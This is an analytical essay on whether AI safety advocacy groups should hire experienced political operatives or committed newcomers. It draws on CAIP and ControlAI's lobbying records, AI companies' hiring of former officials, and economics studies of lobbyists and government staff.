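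Green-Lowe had a stake in the result, because Open Philanthropy had decided not to fund CAIP shortly before he did the count. But he sent a draft to all five funders a week before publishing, and several corrected factual errors, so the biographical details are probably sound. He had separately estimated that AI governance employed three researchers for every advocate, and he thought funders' backgrounds had led them to favour research. That explanation is less certain, because a funder that already preferred research would also tend to hire researchers.

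The census also counts only the people who give out money, so it can't show whether experienced advocates persuade more legislators than newcomers. At most it suggests that funders may be poor judges of advocates, which is another reason not to read much into CAIP's failure to raise money.

Some of the figures may soon have been out of date. By October 2025 Open Philanthropy had a director of government relations and was advertising for policy advisers with a strong record of changing federal policy. It offered total starting compensation of about $184,000, or $225,000 for senior advisers, while CAIP had offered $100,000 to $140,000 for a government relations director.

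### Whether funders can rely on outside advice

Funders could make up for a lack of political experience by consulting people who have it. Green-Lowe knew that they did this, but private conversations had led him to believe that many of these advisers were first-time congressional fellows who had recently moved to Washington. Senior people may not speak candidly in front of someone so junior, and a fellow who has only seen divided government may misjudge how Congress behaves when one party controls both chambers and the presidency. Funders knew the fellows socially, and Green-Lowe feared that they would give their friends' advice too much weight.

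This complaint rests on conversations that nobody else can check. If it is right, training newcomers has a drawback that placement figures like Horizon's don't measure. A fellow may be useful to a congressional office and still not be ready to advise a funder on which lobbying campaign to back.

Green-Lowe also argued that advisers had too little power. A grantmaker who overrules a manager on an adviser's word may face consequences at work, while one who ignores the adviser faces none and doesn't have to record the decision. So he wanted funders to employ political experts full-time.

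Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, defended Open Philanthropy in a discussion on the site. Habryka said that the relevant teams had only about ten people, and that a funder had to select them for so many traits that also requiring long policy experience was an extremely high bar. Open Philanthropy had helped to found CSET, talked often to people at RAND and could consult plenty of experts. Habryka said that Lightcone likewise ran its conference venue without an architect or a zoning expert on its core team.

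Green-Lowe replied that most people at CSET and RAND were not "in politics", because they wrote papers about which policies would be good. He said a funder that wanted political expertise had to talk to people who had worked on campaigns, served in government or led groups that press particular politicians to take specific actions. He agreed that hiring any one person too quickly was usually a mistake, but thought a funder could avoid this by keeping several openings posted and vetting each candidate carefully.

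Another participant thought in-house experts were more valuable than advisers because they also knew the funder's side, had passed its tests for commitment, and could take instructions from a manager, who would have to ask advisers for favours. This participant pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI staff their policy teams with former federal officials. Mikhail Samin, who had some experience of campaigns in an authoritarian country, added that Open Philanthropy's staff often didn't know which questions to ask.

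Samin's point seems to be the strongest objection to Habryka's analogy. Someone who renovates a building without an architect will learn of the mistake when the city refuses a permit, but a funder that backs the wrong campaign may never learn of it, because the bill would probably have failed anyway. However, Samin's main evidence was a second-hand story, without details, about a blunder by Open Philanthropy. Habryka's point about small teams also holds, since a political expert on a team of ten takes a place that someone else would have filled. The case for hiring one is weaker for a funder that makes one political grant a year than for one that makes twenty.

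### ControlAI's junior staff

ControlAI's experience is the best evidence for newcomers. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, April 2026) describes how the group campaigns for an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI). It runs its lobbying much like a company runs sales. Staff email legislators, follow up until they get a meeting, explain the risk of extinction plainly, and then ask the legislator to support a public statement. ControlAI counts the successes at each step and adjusts its pitch.

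Miotti and colleagues argue that because the targets are numbers, even a new graduate can be told to increase one. Their main example is Canada, where one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 legislators in about half a year and helped bring about several parliamentary hearings on AI risk. In the United States, a staff of about one briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in five months. Across all countries, 120 legislators had signed the statement, and in the UK about half of the legislators ControlAI briefed went on to support it.

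ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, clarified in a later comment that the organisation's work with legislators always began with people who had no insider networks and between zero and a few years of policy experience. They also had help from better-known colleagues, including Connor Leahy, who had spoken to members of the House of Lords in 2023 about extinction and now leads ControlAI's American work.

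ControlAI reached about 18 congressional offices a month with roughly one person. CAIP averaged about 17 meetings a month, and its job advertisement mentions two government relations directors. These figures don't establish that ControlAI's newcomers were more productive, because CAIP's staff also drafted bills and ran events, some of their meetings were probably return visits, and many took place in 2024, when AI mattered less to Congress. The figures do show that a newcomer can get meetings, which is often the first thing people doubt.

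It's less clear that the results would continue as the group grows. When a reader asked how well the third, fourth and fifth American hires would do, Miotti expected them to do at least as well as the first, because they would inherit a tested pitch and a longer list of supporters. That may be right, but the most receptive offices tend to agree to meetings first, and Congress has only 535 voting members. The plan was also a fundraising appeal, so ControlAI had every reason to present its method as cheap and repeatable.

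ControlAI still sees some value in connections. In a fundraising appeal, it says that with $500 million a year it would hire advocates with very strong existing networks. It also asks readers to introduce it to donors, because an introduction from a trusted person goes much further than a cold email. The same is presumably true when approaching a senator's chief of staff. In its *Policy Advisor / Senior Policy Advisor* listing, ControlAI describes military or national security experience as a strong plus and asks for credibility with Republicans.

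If an employer can measure whether someone is doing the job, it has less need to hire believers, according to the first section's argument about supervision. A professional with no view on superintelligence could also be told to collect signatures. ControlAI's best reply would be that its staff have to keep talking about extinction after repeated refusals, and that a professional with a reputation to protect might start talking about something else.

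### Signatures and legislation

ControlAI asked British legislators to support a statement that says leading scientists and chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also warns that superintelligence would threaten security and urges the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems, but it doesn't mention a ban. Signatures don't measure the same thing as legislation, because a legislator can sign the statement without drafting anything, giving up another priority or voting against their party.

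ControlAI knows that a signature is only a first step, and has added a stricter measure, the number of public declarations about extinction or preventing superintelligence by legislators it has already briefed. By April 2026 it had counted 21 in the UK. It had also prompted two debates in the House of Lords and helped to submit an amendment on emergency shutdown powers. Miotti has since publicised a first American bill to ban superintelligent AI. These steps come closer to changing the law, but most bills die in committee, and a bill's introduction doesn't show which advocate persuaded its sponsor.

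The Senate's 2025 fight over state AI laws shows how different the later stages can be. Senator Ted Cruz wanted a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. He offered a five-year version with exceptions to Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had campaigned on children's safety online. Opponents sent Blackburn more than a hundred signatures from children's safety groups, and lawyers at LawAI quickly wrote an analysis arguing that the exceptions wouldn't protect children. Blackburn withdrew her support for the compromise, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

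Signatures probably helped there, because they came from groups Blackburn cared about and arrived days before a vote. Knowing whose names to collect, and when, takes the political judgement that experienced people are supposed to have. ControlAI's newcomers have shown they can get legislators to take a first position on AI. There is much less evidence about how they would handle a negotiation like this one. CAIP's three accepted edits add only a little.

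### The Effective Ventures tally

An insider at Effective Ventures found that outside experts had mixed results there (see the first section), and concluded that the results gave no reason to favour experience over commitment.

Another participant in that forum exchange asked whether Effective Ventures had brought in the experts only after a problem had started. If insiders had created the problem, an expert would inherit decisions that didn't suit their way of working. The participant compared this to adding a new player to an American football team trained for a different style of attack. The same expert might have done well if they had been there from the start.

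This would make the tally unfair to experts, but it also suggests that an organisation can't get the full benefit of a veteran by adding one to a team that newcomers have already shaped. CAIP, at least, hired its specialists while still building its programme. The problems of running a charity may also have little in common with those of lobbying, so the tally should count for less than either group's experience in Congress.

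### Programmes for experienced people

Several programmes now try to bring experienced people into AI policy instead of waiting for newcomers to gain experience. The Horizon Institute launched one of them, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, in summer 2026 to place people in the executive branch. fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) describes the posts as full-time and year-long. In a notice that Opportunity Desk reproduces, Horizon says its regular fellowship is for people moving into public service, while the new one is for people who can contribute from their first day. Horizon encourages former government staff to apply. Relevant experience includes policy or technical work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and China.

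Horizon created the fellowship because new White House directives had given agencies urgent work on AI security. Its guide to these directives, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, shows how quickly a veteran's knowledge can go out of date. It reports that the Treasury, which had very little to do with AI policy six months earlier, now had to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and help design a classified test of AI models. Someone who had spent ten years learning which officials mattered on AI would have had to learn again, though probably faster than a newcomer.

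Horizon also runs a part-time online programme for people considering a move. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) lists experienced policy professionals who have recently become interested in AI among those who should apply. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* accepts both early-career people and experienced people from neighbouring fields. The right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation has a fellowship for mid-career staff, and the fellowship's alumni may find it easier than most to get Republicans to listen to them.

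None of these programmes requires applicants to have a fixed view of catastrophic risk. They are betting that professionals who have become curious about AI will learn enough to take the danger seriously, whereas ControlAI is betting that committed people can learn the job. The programmes' bet may be quicker to test, because a professional can attend an evening course for a few months without leaving their post, while a newcomer needs years to build a network. CAIP advertised for applicants who already had both a policy career and a concern about catastrophic risk.

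### AI companies and former officials

AI companies have hired people whom few safety groups could afford. In June 2026, OpenAI recruited Dean Ball to lead a new policy team. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) describes Ball as the architect of Trump's AI Action Plan. In November, Trump's former Army Secretary, Dan Driscoll, joined OpenAI as "Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization" (Nitzberg, 2026, *Former Trump Army secretary lands new job at tech company*), two months after leaving the Pentagon. A professor at American University thought the move could raise concerns about conflicts of interest (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*).

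Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had hired lobbyists and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google. Anthropic has recruited from both parties. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* reports that it added a former Trump official to its board and uses lobbying firms with ties to each party. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of such moves, lists several former Biden officials on Anthropic's staff, including three from the National Security Council and Joel Meyer, who set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force.

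These companies presumably expect a return on such hires, which supports the view in the LessWrong discussion that political experience is worth having in-house. But they want government contracts and building permits as well as favourable laws, and they can fairly easily tell whether they have won a contract. A group trying to prevent a catastrophe has less evidence for judging its staff. Ball and Meyer had also both worked on AI in government, so they brought knowledge of the subject as well as contacts and knowledge of Washington.

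The hiring also makes it harder for safety groups to find people who have policy experience and are concerned about AI. Anthropic is probably their closest competitor for these people, because a former official who is worried about catastrophic risk could see a job there as a way to reduce it.

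## Studies of experience and shared goals in government and lobbying

Economists and political scientists have gathered evidence on several questions in the hiring debate, though the studies below come from outside AI policy. They cover Senate aides who became lobbyists, House staff, federal procurement officers and health workers in Zambia. Each tests one part of the argument, such as whether contacts are worth more than subject knowledge, or whether officials do worse work under a president they oppose. None compares an experienced professional with a committed newcomer in the same job.

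### What a lobbyist's contacts are worth

A former Senate aide brings a lobbying firm both contacts and knowledge of how the Senate works, so high fees alone don't show which one clients are paying for. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separated the two by looking at what happened to former aides' lobbying revenue when the senators they had worked for left office. The aides knew as much about procedure as before but had lost a contact in power. Their revenue fell by 24%, and by more if the senator was senior. The loss was about $182,000 a year per lobbyist, according to passages that the economics blog Conversable Economist (2012) quotes from the paper. This figure measures what clients pay for the lobbyist's services, not the lobbyist's salary.

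Former aides' lobbying revenue dropped suddenly when the senator they had worked for left office. If the cause were that weaker aides had worked for senators whose careers were already fading, revenue should have declined gradually, as Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen explain in *The Power of K Street*. The drop also lasted at least three years, so these lobbyists evidently struggled to replace the contact.

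Former aides kept about three-quarters of the revenue, but the method can't show how much of that came from knowledge, because they also know other senators and many of their staff. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections*, McCrain (2018) matched lobbying disclosures to the job histories of congressional staff and found that ties to former coworkers still on the Hill were the main reason for these lobbyists' higher value.

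McCrain's *Cashing In On Connections*, a summary of an earlier draft, counts as a tie anyone who ever shared an office with the lobbyist and still worked in Congress during the lobbyist's first year in the new job. Having 128 ties rather than 70 predicted $155,000 more revenue in a year, or about $2,700 per extra tie. McCrain adjusted for job title and for which chamber the person had worked in, but lobbyists with more ties may also be better at the work.

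A network of contacts among congressional staff shrinks gradually as people leave, while a tie to one senator can end in a day. The average House aide in Kao and Ji's *Puppetmasters or Pawns* (2025) stayed in Congress for just over two years. LegiStorm (2026), which tracks congressional staff, counted a record 866 members and aides who left Congress to lobby in 2025, 60% more than in 2024, and each had presumably been someone else's contact there.

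An employer who hires a senior aide straight from Congress may not benefit from the aide's best contact at first. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* describes a 2007 law that barred former staffers who had earned at least 75% of a member's salary from lobbying their old office for a year. Some staffers kept their pay just below the threshold, so a candidate's last salary may matter as much as their title.

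### Contacts compared with subject knowledge

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014), the largest of the lobbying studies, covers about 37,000 federal lobbyists between 1999 and 2008. It counts a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist gave money to the politician's campaign, and as a specialist if at least a quarter of their work, by value, was on the same issue in every year they were active.

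Bertrand and colleagues then compared the fees on about 191,000 reports filed by outside lobbying firms, adjusting for the issues, the year and the size of the team. Clients paid 8% to 10% more when at least one lobbyist was connected to a politician who worked on the issue, and 3% to 5% more when the team included a relevant specialist. The average fee per report was $63,200, so a connection added roughly $5,000 to $6,300 and a specialist roughly $1,900 to $3,200. When they estimated the value of individual lobbyists who had worked in several teams, those with connections still earned more, but specialists did not.

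Lobbyists also followed their politicians to new subjects. If a member moved from a health committee to a defence committee, lobbyists connected to that member became more likely to take up defence. Lobbyists and politicians who were connected had 17% to 77% more new issues in common than other pairs, depending on the method. This suggests that clients were not mainly looking for someone who understood defence.

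When spending on an issue rose, most of the lobbyists who began working on it were non-specialists, and the existing specialists earned no more than before. Something similar may be happening with AI, as more companies and advocacy groups pay people to lobby on it. A newcomer who has studied AI for years might therefore face a lot of competition from generalists with better contacts. But the study's definition of a specialist is loose enough to include a lobbyist who bills a quarter of their time to AI but can't explain to an aide how anyone tests a model for dangerous capabilities.

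Bertrand and colleagues also tested whether clients pay extra for lobbyists who combine expertise with connections, and found no sizable premium. Safety groups often want both in one person but can seldom find it. The finding suggests that a group may lose little by sending a well-connected lobbyist and a technical expert to the same meeting instead.

A change in political control can also make contacts less valuable for all of a party's lobbyists at once. In the first year of George W. Bush's second term, when Republicans held the White House and Congress, Republican lobbyists brought in up to 30% more money than Democratic ones. The gap was much smaller under a Democratic president or a Democratic Congress. A safety group that hires all its veterans from the party in power therefore risks losing more of the value of its contacts at the next election than a group that hires from both parties.

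### Why revenue is a poor measure of influence

Lobbying revenue measures what clients will pay, and clients have reasons to pay that have little to do with changing a law. They may want early news of a committee's plans, or somebody to blame if a bill goes badly. Like AI safety groups, they also find it hard to check what a lobbyist achieved. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a 2019 review by Bombardini and Trebbi, lists lobbying's effect on policy choices among the field's main unresolved problems.

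Prices also depend on scarcity, so Bertrand and colleagues' figures don't show that a contact is twice as persuasive as an expert. If a hundred people can explain an issue well and only three can get the committee chair on the phone, the three will charge more, even if the explanation is what changes the chair's mind. Bertrand and colleagues interpret their results this way, concluding that contacts are scarcer than expertise.

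The fee comparisons leave out in-house lobbyists, who made up about 40% of the people in the data. Advocacy groups such as the AI Policy Network advertise for this kind of lobbyist. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also warn that their estimates don't easily extend to lobbyists who never worked in government, a group that includes most newcomers. Still, companies that could buy either asset have kept paying more for contacts, so they probably get something for the money.

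### Experienced staff inside Congress

Studies of congressional staff are closer to policy because they count bills instead of fees. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) used House staffing data from 1994 to 2013 and found that members with more experienced legislative staff advanced more bills, and more significant ones. Most of the benefit went to committee chairs, who have powers that experienced staff know how to use, and to the most junior members, who lack experience of their own. Kao and Ji summarise the study as finding no gain for the average member.

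Crosson and colleagues, as quoted by the Center for Effective Lawmaking, suggest that experienced aides help by negotiating details and navigating House procedure. Safety groups make much the same case for hiring veterans. But good lawmakers may also attract experienced staff, in which case the aides would get credit for their boss's skill.

Kao and Ji tried to separate the effect of aides from that of their offices by following about 2,800 House aides who changed offices between 2016 and 2022. If an aide's new office starts writing more bills and the old one starts writing fewer, the aide probably deserves some of the credit. They found that staff accounted for at least 40% of the gap in bills written between high-output and low-output offices, and that the effect began as soon as an aide joined. This shows that whom an office hires matters, but not that experience is the reason. Aides contributed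 less to writing bills after they became chief of staff. The number of bills written is also a generous measure of success.

Kao and Ji's results on ideology may matter more for the question of commitment. Members accounted for most of the differences between offices on the usual left-right issues, but staff accounted for about 80% on less partisan ones. Many questions about advanced AI don't yet divide neatly by party, so an aide's own views could have a large effect on what an office proposes. A sponsor who places a committed fellow might welcome that influence, but critics of such fellowships fear it. The data come from the House payroll, so they wouldn't include fellows paid by outside organisations.

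Ambition can also affect an aide's work. Shepherd and You found in *Exit Strategy* that offices were more productive when they employed staffers who later became lobbyists, especially in those staffers' final terms. These offices also sponsored more bills on health and commerce, the subjects that lobbying clients raise most often, and gave lobbying firms more access. These are correlations, and the staffers may have been better than their colleagues. But they are consistent with the worry that a professional who is thinking about their next job will work hard and also favor the people who might offer it.

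### Working for a goal one doesn't share

When the presidency changes party, a civil servant keeps the same experience and job but has a new boss whose politics they may oppose, so researchers can study shared goals separately from skill. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 to voter registrations. Political appointees turned over with the president's party but civil servants didn't, so a sizeable share of civil servants were always working under a president of the other party.

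In a 2021 draft, Spenkuch and colleagues compared the same procurement officers under different presidents. When an officer's party differed from the president's, cost overruns on the contracts they oversaw were higher by 8% of the average overrun. If contracts normally ran $100,000 over budget, a mismatched officer's would run about $108,000 over. They think the most likely explanation is that mismatched officers had lower morale and so were less motivated to do the job well.

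This is a much smaller loss than in the first section's invented example of a poorly supervised professional. But procurement leaves a record of costs, and the loss from a mismatch could be much larger in work that is harder to check. The draft also found that Democrats were the largest group in the civil service and were more overrepresented at senior levels. A safety group that recruits agency veterans without regard to party will therefore tend to hire Democrats, which won't help it with the present administration.

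Employers may also worry that good career prospects attract people who care less about the mission. The economist Oriana Bandiera said in an interview with the American Economic Association that Zambian health officials wondered whether offering a career ladder would bring in people with "less sense of community". Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues tested this in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (2020) by varying how prominently recruitment material presented career opportunities during a national recruitment drive for a new health job.

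Applicants who responded to the career message were less concerned with helping others on average, as the officials had feared. But the difference existed only among the less talented. The message also attracted more talented people who cared just as much as the others, and these people got the jobs. They performed better, and child malnutrition fell by 25%, according to the published results of Ashraf and colleagues. *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee, 2015), an earlier version, reported 29% more household visits and twice as many community meetings.

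So an employer that selects well can hire committed people even from a less committed pool of applicants. But this is weak evidence that an AI safety group should advertise better pay and prospects. Many talented Zambians presumably wanted to help their communities before they saw the advertisement, while far fewer talented lobbyists already worry about human extinction, and a group can't select for a concern that hardly anyone in the pool has. The experiment also concerned talent, not experience, since the job was new and no applicant could have done it before.

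### Credibility when the source is known

The 2023 reports on Horizon raised the question of whether an aide trusts advice less after learning who paid for it. The lobbying data offer only indirect evidence. About 17% of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a politician belonged to the opposite party, and the share was about nine percentage points higher among specialists. Bertrand and colleagues infer that politicians are more willing to hear from someone in the other party if that person knows the subject.

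They draw on a theory in which a politician can learn more from two informed lobbyists with opposite biases than from one, because each makes it harder for the other to exaggerate. If so, an aide could learn from both a Meta lobbyist and a safety group funded by Coefficient Giving without fully trusting either. But specialists from the opposite party made up only 7.6% of the lobbyists connected to a politician, while non-specialists from the same party made up 59.1%.

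Personal trust may explain some of this. Bertrand and colleagues quote a 2006 speech in which John Boehner, then a Republican leader in the House, said that members couldn't tell honest lobbyists from dishonest ones without long-standing relationships. A newcomer lacks those relationships, regardless of employer.

None of these studies randomly varied what staff knew about a source's funding. A researcher could do that by sending the same AI memo to similar offices, naming Coefficient Giving as the funder in some copies and a technology company in others, and comparing how many aides asked for a meeting. This would give much better evidence of how much the EA label hurts an advocate than anything in the lobbying records. In those records, a connection means a campaign donation, and nothing shows whether the politician believed the lobbyist.

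### What carries over to AI policy

The findings on contacts probably apply best to AI policy, because AI lobbyists approach the same offices and lose contacts through the same elections and resignations. But the data are old, and some contacts will be at the wrong agencies, since agencies such as the Treasury have only just taken on AI work.

The procurement study is harder to apply, because sharing a president's party is not much like sharing a concern about existential risk. A Democrat working under a Republican president may actively dislike what the government is doing, whereas a lobbyist who has never thought about AI has no such objection to a safety group's goals. The 8% figure could therefore overstate the effect of indifference. It might apply better to someone who thinks warnings of extinction are nonsense and takes the job anyway.

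People who share a concern about AI can also belong to different parties. A Republican and a Democrat who both fear losing control of AI could not both match the president's party, but a safety group could send them to the Hill with the same request and would probably get into more offices than if it sent only one of them.
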